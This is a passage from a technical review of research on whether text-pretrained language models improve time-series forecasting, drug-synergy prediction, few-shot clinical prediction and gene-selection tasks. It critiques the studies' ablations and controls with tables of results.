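| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.3% | 15% | 355 s |
| t0-gamma (dedicated forecaster) | 64.5% | 77.3% | 27% | 0.04 s |
| TS-ICL (dedicated forecaster) | 61.3% | 80.4% | −12% | 0.08 s |

The two language models led overall, even though the scoring disadvantaged them by using only their median forecasts. Written reasoning helped a good deal, and with less of it Gemini's score fell to 58.2%, below t0-gamma. On new values, the language models were far ahead when one driver changed (75% for both) but fell behind t0-gamma when five changed together. Claude had similar difficulty with tables in which the signal is spread over many columns.

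These tasks are closer to regression from examples than to continuing a series, so they don't refute the conclusion of Xu and colleagues. They also don't separate the effect of knowing about power grids or traffic from the effect of learning from the numbers, because Ashok and colleagues varied nothing between tasks that would distinguish the two.

Written context gives a language model a clearer advantage in principle. If a factory announces that it will close next week, its past electricity use contains no sign of the closure, and a forecaster that takes only numbers can't use the announcement. Yet models that combine a series with text often fail to beat models that use the series alone. Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, suspected that much of the text in existing datasets is useless, since developers often pair series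 with news articles without checking whether the articles help.

A language model was shown both the past and the future of a series and wrote a plausible scenario that would help someone predict the change. The test set included only scenarios that improved GPT-5.2's forecast, which left 904 cases. These scenarios also helped other language models, so the selection didn't merely pick cases where GPT-5.2 was lucky. DoubleCast, a version of Chronos that also takes in text through a language model, was then trained on 7.4 million unfiltered scenarios. It consistently beat the original Chronos on the test set and also beat number-only methods on a separate benchmark with real context.

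The main test is easier than real forecasting because the writer of each scenario had already seen the outcome the model had to predict. The test shows that a model can use informative text, but not how often such text exists before the event.

Newer systems divide the work between the two kinds of model. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' *TimeOmni-o1* (2026), a language model infers from the text when an event will act, in which direction and how strongly, and Chronos-2 produces the forecast using that reasoning as an extra input. The combination did better than either model alone in most of the domains they tested. In both systems, the language model contributes information about events. The second design tests whether it can also contribute useful information about the shape of a series.

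### Removing the language model

Writing readings as digits takes many tokens, so most methods that train on time series cut the series into patches instead. A history of 512 readings makes 16 patches of 32. A small trained layer converts each patch into a vector the same size as the language model's token vectors, and the pretrained network processes the 16 vectors. Another trained layer then converts the output into predictions of, for example, the next 96 readings. One such method, OneFitsAll, essentially applies the approach of Lu and colleagues to forecasting, with most of GPT-2 frozen.

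Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) examined OneFitsAll and two other popular methods, Time-LLM and CALF, in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* Time-LLM uses a trained layer to express the patches in terms of LLaMA's word vectors, then passes them through a frozen LLaMA. CALF treats each measured variable as a token and trains small corrections to GPT-2's weights. For each method, they built three ablations: one removing the language model, one replacing it with a single attention layer, and one replacing it with a single small transformer block. They kept all other parts the same and trained them as usual.

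The study used 13 datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather, exchange rates and Covid deaths, and two measures of error, which makes 26 comparisons per method. The third column below counts the comparisons in which one of the ablations had the lowest error. The last column compares the original only with the version that has no language model, using the study's reported errors.

| Method | Language model | An ablation was best | Without it, error was lower / higher / equal |
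|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | LLaMA, frozen | 26 of 26 | 16 / 9 / 1 |
| CALF | GPT-2, small corrections | 22 of 26 | 18 / 7 / 1 |
| OneFitsAll | GPT-2, mostly frozen | 19 of 26 | 13 / 11 / 2 |

The third column makes the ablations look better than they are, because the language model had to beat all three of them to come first. If all four versions were equally good, an ablation would come first by chance in three-quarters of the comparisons, or 19.5 out of 26. The OneFitsAll result is therefore about what we would expect if GPT-2 made no difference. In the last column, which is a fairer comparison, the language model looks useless in OneFitsAll and slightly harmful in the other two.

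It is certainly expensive. On the weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train and its ablations took about two.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the language models helped the forecasting methods use the order of the readings. If so, shuffling the input should hurt each full method more than its ablations. On hourly data from an electricity transformer, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and its ablations' error by 50% to 56%. On weekly influenza data, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 99% and its ablations' error by 73% to 77%, but the other two methods showed no consistent difference from their ablations on that data.

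In the most direct test of pretraining, Tan and colleagues used CALF on eight datasets. A randomly initialised GPT-2, trained in full, had a lower error than the pretrained one in nine of 16 comparisons. When both networks stayed frozen, the pretrained one had the lower error in 14 of 16. This second result matters, although Tan and colleagues give it little weight.

Finally, they trained on only 10% of each dataset, where prior knowledge should help most. Time-LLM did better than its version without LLaMA in seven comparisons and worse in six. Even this small lead may be overstated, because Time-LLM's scores came from its developers' paper rather than a new run. Removing GPT-2 from CALF lowered the error in 12 of 14 comparisons, though often by only about 0.001. However, a tenth of the data isn't very little. In the hourly transformer data, it is still about 1,000 time steps of seven variables.

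### A reply with eight billion observations

In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier tests were too small, because training on one dataset at a time gives a language model no chance to show that it generalises. They trained one forecaster on 55 datasets together, then tested it on held-out readings from ten of them and on seven datasets it had never seen. The training and unseen datasets together contain more than 8 billion observations.

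Their forecaster uses the full GPT-2 in one of two ways. In the frozen design, a trained layer first expresses the patches in terms of GPT-2's word vectors, much as in Time-LLM. In the trained design, training updates all of GPT-2's weights along with the rest of the forecaster. They compared each design with the same network started from random weights and with a version without a language model. The dataset counts in the table are based on mean squared error, averaged over forecasts of 96 to 720 steps.

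| Comparison | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen: pretrained beats random | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 |
| Frozen: pretrained beats no language model | 6 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| Frozen: random beats no language model | 1 of 10 | 1 of 7 |
| Trained: pretrained beats random | 7 of 10 | 5 of 7 |
| Trained: pretrained beats no language model | 8 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| Trained: random beats no language model | 8 of 10 | 7 of 7 |

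The first row strongly favors pretrained weights over random ones, and Qiu and colleagues conclude from it that forecasts consistently benefit from the language model's prior knowledge. However, part of the gap arises because the random weights make forecasts worse. The third row shows that a frozen random network is usually worse than no network, and by mean absolute error it was worse on all 17 datasets. Its fixed random layers distort the signal, and the small trained layers on either side can't fully correct the distortion.

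The share of the gap between random and pretrained weights that reflects a real benefit varies a lot. On hourly data from electrical transformers, the error was 0.471 with random weights, 0.447 with pretrained weights and 0.438 with no language model, so pretrained GPT-2 beat the random network but still made the forecasts worse than having no language model. On NASDAQ share prices, which were not in the forecaster's training data, the three errors were 1.955, 0.735 and 1.854, so almost the whole gap was a real benefit.

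The frozen GPT-2 thus seems to help on most unseen datasets, but not necessarily because it processes sequences well. Qiu and colleagues put a text prompt before the patches, giving the dataset's name, some background and statistics of the recent readings. A frozen random network can't interpret such a prompt. They report that leaving the prompt out made forecasts noticeably worse, especially on unseen datasets. Some of the benefit may come from GPT-2 recalling information associated with the dataset's name, or from having the statistics written out, and the ablations can't separate these effects from reuse of the weights to process sequences.

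The trained design compares pretrained and random weights more fairly, because a random network can learn to be useful. Pretraining won on 12 of the 17 datasets. A fair coin would come up heads at least 12 times in 17 tosses about 7% of the time, so the count alone is only suggestive. The sizes of the differences strengthen the evidence a little, since pretraining reduced the error by up to 27% where it helped (on wind data) and raised it by at most 9% where it hurt. A trained random network also beat the version without a language model on 15 of the 17 datasets, so much of what the language model adds in this design comes from having a large transformer to train, whatever its starting weights.

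Qiu and colleagues also compared their forecasters with Chronos and two other dedicated models, none of which had trained on the seven unseen datasets. The version with a frozen GPT-2 had a lower error than all three on five of the datasets. The corresponding version with no language model also had a lower error than all three on three datasets, so the mixture of training data or the design of the surrounding layers must account for some of the lead.

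Their most useful finding is that, in the frozen design, GPT-2 lowered the error on datasets whose behaviour shifts over time, such as exchange rates, and raised it on four steadier ones, including road traffic and electricity use. They also trained a small switch that sends each patch either through GPT-2 or around it. On the four steadier datasets, it sent 14% to 21% of the patches through GPT-2. On the unseen datasets, it sent 65% to 84% through, but only 14% to 26% when GPT-2 had random weights. The switch did not reliably identify where GPT-2 helped. On one unseen dataset, it sent 78% of the patches through GPT-2 even though the version without GPT-2 was more accurate.

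### The shared-manifold hypothesis

If text-trained weights do help, it isn't obvious what a network could learn from Wikipedia that applies to exchange rates. Roger and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. As a network processes text, its internal state at each token is a point in a high-dimensional space, and these points lie near a much smaller surface, or manifold. Text contains repetition, gradual drift and sudden changes of subject, and they argue that learning to predict it shapes the manifold so that paths along it resemble time series. Training on real series would then only need to pick out the right directions.

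They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, first without training it on any time series. They passed 1,920 Wikipedia excerpts of 512 tokens through the frozen network and collected its internal state at every token from all 28 layers, which makes 28,672 numbers per token. A linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of those numbers, turned each token into one value and each excerpt into a curve of 512 points:

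ŷ_t = w · h_t + b

where h_t is the state at token t, and w and b are the same for all excerpts. No excerpt had a correct curve. Instead, the training repeatedly found a real series close to each curve and adjusted w and b to bring the two closer, with a penalty if the curves became too alike.

The resulting curves matched 686 different real series out of a bank of 10,000. With a randomly initialised network they matched 54, and with random tokens in place of text only 4, so the variety depends on both the trained weights and real text. On 1,000 new excerpts, the mean squared distance to the nearest real series was 0.72. Both curves have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so this distance equals 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation, and 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. That is a moderate resemblance, given that each curve was compared with its best match among 10,000 series.

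A curve can resemble a time series without helping to predict it, so Roger and colleagues tested text-derived curves as forecasts on 500 real series. For each series, they found the curve that best matched the first half and used the rest of that curve as the forecast. The mean squared error was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for repeating the last observed value. But the text-derived forecast was better in only 37% of cases. Its average error was lower because it avoided some very large errors, for example where a series had just jumped to an unusual level.

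Repeating the last value is also an easy baseline to beat on this measure. If a series just fluctuates at random around a fixed level, repeating the last value gives twice the squared error of predicting that level, because the last value includes its own random deviation. A forecast that drifts back towards the average could therefore beat this baseline without capturing any other pattern in the series. Comparing the forecasts with the historical average, or with a bank of computer-generated smooth curves, would show whether training on text adds more than this.

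### Faster training

The stronger evidence comes from training Qwen3-0.6B to forecast. Roger and colleagues sorted the values of each series into 1,024 bins and used one existing token for each bin, so forecasting became next-token prediction. They compared training from pretrained weights with training from random weights.

They first measured whether different series pull the weights in the same direction. For each of 32 series, they computed the gradient, which gives the direction in weight space that increases the error fastest (training moves the opposite way). Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients:

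alignment = average of (g_i · g_j)/(‖g_i‖‖g_j‖) over all pairs i ≠ j

Gradient alignment is 1 if the gradients from different series all point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated, in which case a step that helps one series does little for the others. In the pretrained network, alignment was high from the first step and the error fell immediately. In the random network, alignment stayed near zero for the first 64 to 256 steps, and the error began to fall only when alignment rose.

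They also measured how much of the network has to change. LoRA restricts the change in a weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices, called a low-rank update. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, a rank-4 update has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of about a million. The table shows how many times more steps a randomly initialized network with all its weights trained needed to reach the same CRPS as the pretrained one.

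| What they trained in the pretrained network | Saving in steps |
|---|---|
| All weights | 6.8-fold |
| Low-rank updates to attention | 5.2-fold |
| Low-rank updates to attention, plus input and output layers | 3.4-fold |
| Input and output layers only | 2.3-fold |

Small changes to attention preserved most of the reduction in training steps, which fits the idea that the network already has usable directions and needs only slight adjustment. Even with every internal layer frozen, the pretrained network needed fewer than half as many steps as the randomly initialized one.

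These results are consistent with the shared-manifold hypothesis, but better-scaled weights could also produce aligned gradients, and Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the two explanations. The experiments on images suggest two controls that would separate them, shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer and pretraining on brackets instead of text. If pretraining on brackets gave the same saving, the useful manifold would not be specific to language.

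### Does a head start lead to better forecasts?

After 128 training steps with all its weights being trained, Qwen3 had an error (CRPS) of 49.5 in predicting the next value if it had been pretrained on text, and 151.8 if it had started from random weights. By step 4,096, the two versions had similar errors. Roger and colleagues conclude that pretraining speeds up training without changing the final result, although elsewhere they describe the pretrained models as reaching lower error. The two networks' internal representations also ended up highly similar. Pretraining helped less with forecasts 64 time steps ahead, where two of the four training methods showed essentially no benefit even at training step 128.

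A year earlier, a group with several of the same members had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained T5, an older language model from Google, on a large collection of time series, starting from either pretrained or random weights. The randomly initialised networks stopped improving early, while the pretrained ones kept improving until the end of training. The gap appeared at all three model sizes and with three ways of encoding the values. The experiments used three random seeds, whereas Roger and colleagues list only one.

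The random T5 networks may not have reached their limit. The larger ones did no better than the smaller ones, which suggests that they were hard to train with the settings used. Rothermel and colleagues had shown that such comparisons can change substantially when each starting point gets its own learning rate. Riachi and colleagues also point out that the pretrained networks had seen more data in total, so extra training of another kind might have helped as much.

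They also found that a better language model isn't necessarily a better starting point. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further on instructions, forecast worse than a randomly initialized network for the first 6 million tokens of time series training and never matched plain T5. Qiu and colleagues likewise got no consistent improvement from replacing GPT-2 with the much stronger Qwen3. If knowledge of the world learned from text improved forecasts, the stronger models should have had an advantage.

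Tan, Qiu, Roger and their colleagues disagree more in their conclusions than in their data. All three groups found that text-trained weights generally beat random ones when both stay frozen, and Roger and colleagues found the same early in training. After full training, two groups found no difference in final accuracy, and the third found a modest one that was largest on data that shifts over time. Together, the results support the claim that training on text leaves a network able to learn forecasting quickly. They don't establish that it will forecast better than a network with enough time-series data of its own, or that the advantage depends on anything specific to language.

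A model that needs fewer training steps can also still need a lot of data. Roger and colleagues used 128 stretches of time series in each step, so their model had trained on more than 16,000 stretches by step 128. Someone with one short series would have to train on the same few stretches repeatedly, and a faster start might only lead to faster overfitting. They would probably do better with a forecaster already trained on many other series, such as Chronos-2, and a language model alongside it if there is text about what will happen next.

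## Predicting drug synergy and patient outcomes from few cases

A language model can recall little from its training text about exchange rates or electricity readings. It can recall more about experiments on cancer cells, because the names of the drugs, genes and cells appear in thousands of papers, and about hospital records, because medical textbooks describe what the columns measure. If knowledge from text can make up for missing examples, it is most likely to do so in these two areas.

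### Why some tissues have so few results

Two drugs are synergistic if they work better together than one would expect from their separate effects. To decide what to expect, Li and colleagues used the Loewe score, which treats the two drugs as if they were the same compound. Suppose that 10 units of drug A alone kill half the cancer cells in a dish, and that 20 units of drug B alone do the same. If B were just a diluted form of A, then 5 units of A with 10 units of B should also kill half. In general, the expected doses satisfy

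d_A/D_A + d_B/D_B = 1

where d_A and d_B are the doses in the combination, and D_A and D_B are the doses at which each drug alone has the same effect. If the combination kills 60% of the cells instead of 50%, the excess is 10 percentage points. Li and colleagues counted a pair as synergistic if its score was above 5.

The data came from DrugComb, a public database with 718,002 results for 4,226 drugs and 288 cell lines (cells from a tissue sample that laboratories keep growing). These drugs form about 8.9 million pairs, so the database covers less than 0.03% of the possible combinations of drug pair and cell line. Nine common tissues, including lung, breast and skin, account for almost 99% of the results. The other seven have between 39 results (pancreas) and 3,985 (bone). Pancreas cells are hard to collect without damage because the organ lies deep in the abdomen. Cells from the endometrium,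 the lining of the womb, are complicated to grow because the tissue changes through the menstrual cycle.

Li and colleagues considered drug synergy a good test of their hypothesis that what a language model learned from the scientific literature could make up for missing experiments. Robots run synergy experiments in bulk and papers rarely report individual drug pairs, so a model would probably have to infer a pair's synergy from facts about each drug rather than recall it.

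### Where CancerGPT's accuracy comes from

Following TabLLM, Li and colleagues turned each result into a few sentences that name the two drugs, the cell line and the tissue. They also included a number for how strongly each drug inhibits the cells on its own, so a model could learn something from the prompt without recalling anything. Some of the names are poor cues for recall, such as 717906-29-1, a chemical registry number that is the only name one row gives for a drug. Li and colleagues then asked for a one-word answer on whether the synergy is positive.

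The researchers set aside 20% of each tissue's results for testing and fine-tuned on up to 128 of the rest. The endometrium had enough data for only 32 examples, and the pancreas for none. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 only on the rare tissue, but first trained CancerGPT, XGBoost and a model called TabTransformer on the common tissues. TabTransformer is the most informative baseline because it had the same kind of synergy data as CancerGPT but no text, and learned a vector for each drug and cell line from scratch. The table shows the AUROC with no examples from the rare tissue.

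| Tissue | Results | Synergistic | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | CancerGPT | TabTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 39 | 1 | 0.211 | 0.789 | 0.237 | 0.553 |
| Endometrium | 68 | 32 | 0.265 | 0.837 | 0.489 | 0.694 |
| Liver | 213 | 21 | 0.731 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.535 |
| Soft tissue | 352 | 83 | 0.546 | 0.517 | 0.656 | 0.557 |
| Stomach | 1,190 | 109 | 0.551 | 0.419 | 0.794 | 0.804 |
| Urinary tract | 2,458 | 462 | 0.526 | 0.645 | 0.578 | 0.599 |
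| Bone | 3,985 | 253 | 0.507 | 0.498 | 0.625 | 0.706 |

GPT-3's two best scores come from the two smallest datasets. Its pancreas score depends entirely on the rank of one pair. CancerGPT ranked the same pair 30th and GPT-2 ranked it 31st, which is about equally weak evidence of their ability. The endometrium test set has only 14 pairs, and GPT-2's AUROC on it rose from 0.265 to 0.816 after two examples, then fell to 0.224 after four. In the liver test set, only about four pairs are synergistic, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.25.

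The results on the four larger datasets are more reliable. Averaged over them, GPT-2 scored 0.53 and GPT-3 scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, while CancerGPT scored 0.66 and TabTransformer 0.67. The improvement over guessing therefore came almost entirely from labelled results in common tissues, and TabTransformer, which was not trained on text, benefited from them just as much. GPT-3's 0.645 on the urinary tract is the one exception that is probably not noise, since about 90 pairs in that test set were synergistic, but fine-tuning on eight examples lowered the score to 0.496.

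GPT-2's low scores may partly reflect trouble with the answer format. In *CancerGPT for few shot drug pair synergy prediction*, the journal version of the study, Li, Shetty and colleagues (2024) explain that with no examples the models had to write their answers directly, and GPT-2 didn't always give a permitted answer. A model could therefore score poorly even if it had learned something about the two drugs.

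XGBoost is not a useful comparison here because it was still at chance on bone after 128 examples. TabTransformer learned a good deal from the same inputs, so XGBoost probably failed more because of its setup than because the task was difficult.

Other work also suggests that models can predict synergy fairly well from synergy data without text. *SynerGPT* uses a GPT architecture, but according to *Advancing bioinformatics with large language models*, it learns synergy in context without domain-specific knowledge. *A systematic review of molecular representation learning foundation models* reports that SynerGPT's AUROC on unfamiliar drugs was 0.740 with no examples and 0.777 with a few. SynerGPT and CancerGPT were tested on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

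### What GPT-3 gained from more examples

The most favourable evidence for the hypothesis is that GPT-3, after fine-tuning on more examples, caught up with TabTransformer in several of the rare tissues even though it had not trained on the common ones.

| Tissue | GPT-3, 32 examples | GPT-3, 128 examples | TabTransformer, 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.731 | 0.910 | 0.804 |
| Soft tissue | 0.820 | 0.889 | 0.835 |
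| Stomach | 0.690 | 0.724 | 0.869 |
| Urinary tract | 0.516 | 0.572 | 0.622 |
| Bone | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.696 |

GPT-3's scores on bone and soft tissue rose too much to dismiss as noise. GPT-2 showed no similar rise, and with 128 examples it scored 0.518 on bone and 0.384 on soft tissue. Perhaps GPT-3 knew enough about the drugs to learn quickly which ones work together. But Li and colleagues split the results at random, so the same drugs and cell lines can appear in both the training and test sets. GPT-3 could have learned that a drug is often synergistic in a given tissue without knowing what the drug does. Replacing the drug names with codes would have distinguished these explanations, but the study didn't test this. The improvement also came late, as GPT-3 scored 0.341 on bone with four examples, far worse than guessing.

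The GPT-3 model in Li and colleagues' study is Ada, the fastest of four versions OpenAI then offered for fine-tuning. The 175 billion parameters they mention belong to the largest version. Their results therefore don't show that CancerGPT, with 124 million parameters, can match a model more than a thousand times its size.

The journal version ranks the models differently. CancerGPT now does best on the liver, soft tissue and urinary tract, while models without text do best on the endometrium, stomach and bone. Li and colleagues argue that patterns from common tissues carry over to tissues with similar gene activity, while predictions for unusual tissues require knowledge from text. This is plausible, but with only seven tissues, a biological reason is easy to find for any ranking. The first version gave a similar explanation for a different ranking. It described bone as too distinctive for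 training on common tissues to help much and the urinary tract as a tissue where such training carried over, whereas the journal version puts each in the opposite group.

Two additions to the journal version test more directly what text contributes. The first is SciFive, a language model with further training on biomedical abstracts and articles. If knowledge from the literature made up for having few cases, SciFive should have had an advantage, but it didn't consistently beat GPT-2. Li and colleagues suggest that its different architecture may explain this.

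The second addition is a comparison between training the whole model and training only the final classifier, with the language model frozen. Training only the classifier was nearly as accurate, and the researchers conclude that the frozen weights already hold substantial prior knowledge. However, CancerGPT's weights had already been trained on synergy results from common tissues. For the other models, the conclusion needs the control Lu and colleagues used, a frozen network with random weights.

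### Asking the model for its reasons

Li and colleagues also examined whether GPT-3 could explain a prediction. They randomly picked one of its correct positive predictions, that the drugs AZD4877 and AZD1208 are synergistic in a bladder cancer cell line, and asked it why. They checked six statements in the answer against the literature and judged four true. In one of the two false statements, GPT-3 cited research on this pair in these cells, but no such study existed. They concluded that the model inferred the synergy by combining separate facts.

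One example can't support that conclusion, especially one chosen from the correct predictions. The question also stated that the drugs were synergistic, so GPT-3 only had to write a plausible-sounding reason. Asking the same question about a pair that isn't synergistic would have been a better test. If the answer were just as fluent and about as accurate, the stated reasons would be no evidence of how the model reached its prediction.

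### Ten patients

Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, used most of the controls that the work on CancerGPT lacks. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on three datasets of hospital patients from after the models' training cutoffs. The tasks were to predict which sepsis patients would die within 30 days, which stomach cancers had spread to the lymph nodes, and which of two types of acute leukaemia a patient had. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes, followed by one new patient. The baselines were logistic regression, two tree ensembles, TabPFN and the similar TabICL.

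With 10 patients, the language models' AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.94, about what the conventional methods achieved with 50. The language models beat every baseline by a statistically significant margin with 10 patients on all three datasets, and with 20 on sepsis and stomach cancer. Both authors work at TinyPred, a company in Paris, so they may have a commercial interest in the result. Still, they chose strong baselines, tested every method on the same 400 patients, and repeated each comparison with nine different training sets.

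The conventional methods had very little data to learn from. About 16% of the sepsis patients died, so a training set of ten patients contains one or two deaths, and each patient has 20 measurements. No method could work out which measurements matter from two deaths alone, but a model that already associates high lactic acid with severe sepsis doesn't need to learn that from the examples.

To test this explanation, Bigan and Dufour removed all context from the prompt. They replaced the column names with codes, dropped the units, rescaled every number to an average of zero, labelled the outcomes 0 and 1, and left out any mention of medicine. The language models' scores fell to the level of the conventional methods. This agrees with the experiments on scientific tables, where most of the advantage with few rows also depended on names.

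Smaller changes had mixed effects. Removing only the units made no difference. Replacing the column names with codes, while keeping the numbers and task description, removed part of the advantage on sepsis and leukaemia but almost none on stomach cancer. In the stomach cancer data, entries such as "T3" (a tumour stage) and "diffuse" can be understood without the column names. Some laboratory values may also be recognisable. For example, someone with medical training might guess that a column of numbers near 140 in a sepsis patient's record is blood sodium. Attaching the names to the wrong columns did more harm than using codes on sepsis but less on leukaemia, and Bigan and Dufour don't know why.

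The language models' scores also varied less between training sets, with a standard deviation 2 to 15 times smaller than the conventional methods'. This stability would be useful in a hospital, but it also suggests that the ten patients hardly affected the predictions. Running the models with no examples would have shown how much the patients in the prompt contributed, but Bigan and Dufour didn't do this.

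A model can rank patients well and still give unusable probabilities. Before correction, the language models gave nearly every patient a probability close to 0 or 1. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises such forecasts heavily when they are wrong. A forecast of 0.99 for a patient who survives gives a squared difference of 0.98, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. After Bigan and Dufour recalibrated the probabilities on the training patients, the Brier score became comparable to that of the best conventional methods. They didn't recalibrate the conventional methods, so they don't claim that language models are better for decisions about individual patients.

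### Does medical text help more than ordinary text?

If the benefit comes from medical knowledge, a model trained on more medical text should do better. *Language Models Are Few-shot Learners for Prognostic Prediction* (Chen, Balan and Brown, 2023), an earlier paper from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, found mixed evidence for this. The researchers predicted which cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy by writing each record as sentences, passing it through a frozen language model and training a single layer on the output. The table shows the AUROC for five versions of BERT and for a transformer trained only on the patients' data.

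| Model | Text it learned from | 4 patients | 18 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | Biomedical papers only | 0.649 | 0.685 |
| BERT | Wikipedia and books | 0.590 | 0.631 |
| ClinicalBERT | General and biomedical text, then hospital notes | 0.604 | 0.558 |
| BioBERT | General text, then biomedical papers | 0.570 | 0.530 |
| SciBERT | Scientific papers | 0.506 | 0.557 |
| Transformer without text | None | 0.593 | 0.653 |

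PubMedBERT did best, but with 18 patients the other three models trained on scientific or medical text all did worse than ordinary BERT. Chen and colleagues suggest that PubMedBERT benefited from being trained only on biomedical text from the start. With five models and so few patients, chance could also explain part of the ranking. A random forest in the same study scored the same as PubMedBERT with six patients (0.643) and nearly the same with 18 (0.672 against 0.685), but it scored lower with 12 (0.527 against 0.663).

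Medical knowledge may be easier to use when a language model comments on data that another model is learning from. Spinal muscular atrophy is a rare disease that weakens the muscles, and doctors divide it into types by severity. In *Large language models as synthetic clinical experts to inform longitudinal rare-disease modeling*, Schächter, Pechmann and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress children's movement test scores into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. A reconstruction can be numerically close but still contain an important error, such as showing a child who can sit as unable to.

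They therefore had a language model judge which type of the disease a set of scores suggested. To check its consistency, they asked about every pair of types in both orders. They then trained a small network to imitate its judgements and penalised reconstructions that changed the type. Disagreement between the types of the original and reconstructed scores fell from about 11% to 7%. That drop is partly expected, since the penalty targets this disagreement. The compressed scores also became better at predicting later milestones, such as standing or walking, which is stronger evidence because the language model hadn't judged those milestones.

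### Hiding the names of genes

AI agents can sometimes answer questions about biological data from gene names alone. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about single-cell datasets, which record the activity of genes in individual cells. The agents are supposed to analyse the data, but the Claude and GPT models answered 85% of the questions correctly without it. After the researchers replaced the gene names with codes, accuracy fell to 22% for Claude and 20% for GPT, excluding one question. This was no better than guessing among four options, which would give 25%.

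The excluded question, about genes linked to age-related macular degeneration (a common cause of blindness), shows that coding gene names doesn't always stop models from remembering an answer. Even with coded names and no data, the models answered it correctly 80% of the time because they recognised the study from its background description and remembered the finding. Gene names may have helped them remember the answers to some of the other questions too. Because there were only ten questions, the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

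Names can even replace an input that a model is supposed to use. BioReason combines a language model with a model of DNA to predict the disease a mutation causes. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026), its accuracy on 1,449 questions was 0.847 both with the correct DNA and with its letters shuffled. The rest of the prompt names the genes and describes how they interact, and that text was evidently enough to reach the same accuracy.

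### Choosing genes and ignoring the results

Researchers often want to choose which genes to switch off in each round of experiments so that they find as many important ones as possible. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024) introduces a language model agent that uses the results of earlier rounds to propose the next batch of genes. The paper reports that the agent found 46% more hits than conventional methods on the harder task of finding genes that cells can survive without. It attributes this to both biological knowledge and reasoning about earlier results.

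Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, separated the two by shuffling the results of each round, so that the agent saw genes paired with the outcomes of other genes. If the agent learned from its experiments, it should have found far fewer hits with this false feedback. The table shows how many hits the agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found in five rounds of 128 genes. The chance column assumes a pool of 18,000 genes, slightly fewer than the datasets contain.

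| Dataset | All hits | Chance | True feedback | Shuffled feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 654 | 23 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 920 | 33 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale | 943 | 34 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 924 | 33 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 924 | 33 | 51.8 | 57.6 |

True feedback made no clear difference on any dataset. On IL2 and IFNG, the agent found more than twice as many hits as it would have by chance, so it must have known something about the genes beforehand. IL2 concerns a well-studied immune signal. Learning from results would have been most valuable on Sanchez, where the agent's prior knowledge didn't help, but it did no better there than picking genes at random.

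Gupta and colleagues also report that classical methods for choosing experiments consistently beat the agents. This is true on nearly every dataset when the agent uses one of two small open models. On IL2, the best classical method found 148 hits, while the agent with Llama 3.1 8B found 39. But the agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more hits than any classical method on three of the five datasets. The classical methods represented each gene with vectors from the small models, so they might have done better with better vectors. Newer models may also learn more from feedback than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is from 2024.

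The paper's proposed method combines the two approaches. The language model names five promising genes, and a simple procedure fills the rest of the batch with the genes most similar to them. This method matched or beat the classical ones overall, which suggests that the model's knowledge helps decide where to start.

### The same gene under different drugs

Some predictions about named genes look much better than they are. A common task is to predict whether a drug will change the activity of a certain gene. Suppose gene A changes under nine out of ten drugs and gene B under only one. A model that ranks every case of gene A above every case of gene B has an AUROC of 0.90, even if it uses no information about the drugs. When the AUROC is calculated separately for each gene, the same model gets 0.5.

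In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated both scores for several methods. They used two kinds of experiment, treating melanoma cells with drugs and switching off genes in leukaemia cells.

| Method | Drugs, all cases | Drugs, within gene | Genes off, all cases | Genes off, within gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STATE (trained on cell data) | 0.992 | 0.492 | 0.629 | 0.504 |
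| PerturbDiff (trained on cell data) | 0.987 | 0.511 | 0.888 | 0.495 |
| Language model, standard prompt | 0.666 | 0.492 | 0.511 | 0.485 |
| Language model with comparisons | 0.980 | 0.556 | 0.816 | 0.607 |
| Comparisons without a language model | 0.989 | 0.574 | 0.956 | 0.711 |

Within genes, both the language models with standard prompts and the specialised models did no better than chance. The language models could nearly always produce an explanation connecting the drug to the gene. With one standard prompt, Mistral-7B answered yes in 92.1% of cases, when the correct figure was 29.0%. Knowing that a connection is biologically plausible is evidently little help in predicting whether it shows up in a particular kind of cell.

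To improve the predictions, Yuan and colleagues looked up drugs related to the one in question and showed the language model whether each had changed the gene. This raised both scores, but a simple weighted vote over the related drugs, with no language model, scored even higher. Most of the useful information was in the measurements, and a database of known biological relationships was enough to find the relevant ones.

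The same problem could affect CancerGPT. If some drugs are synergistic with many partners, a model could score well by learning which drugs those are. Li and colleagues report the AUROC only over all the drug pairs in a tissue, so their results don't show whether any of the models could tell which partners a given drug is synergistic with.

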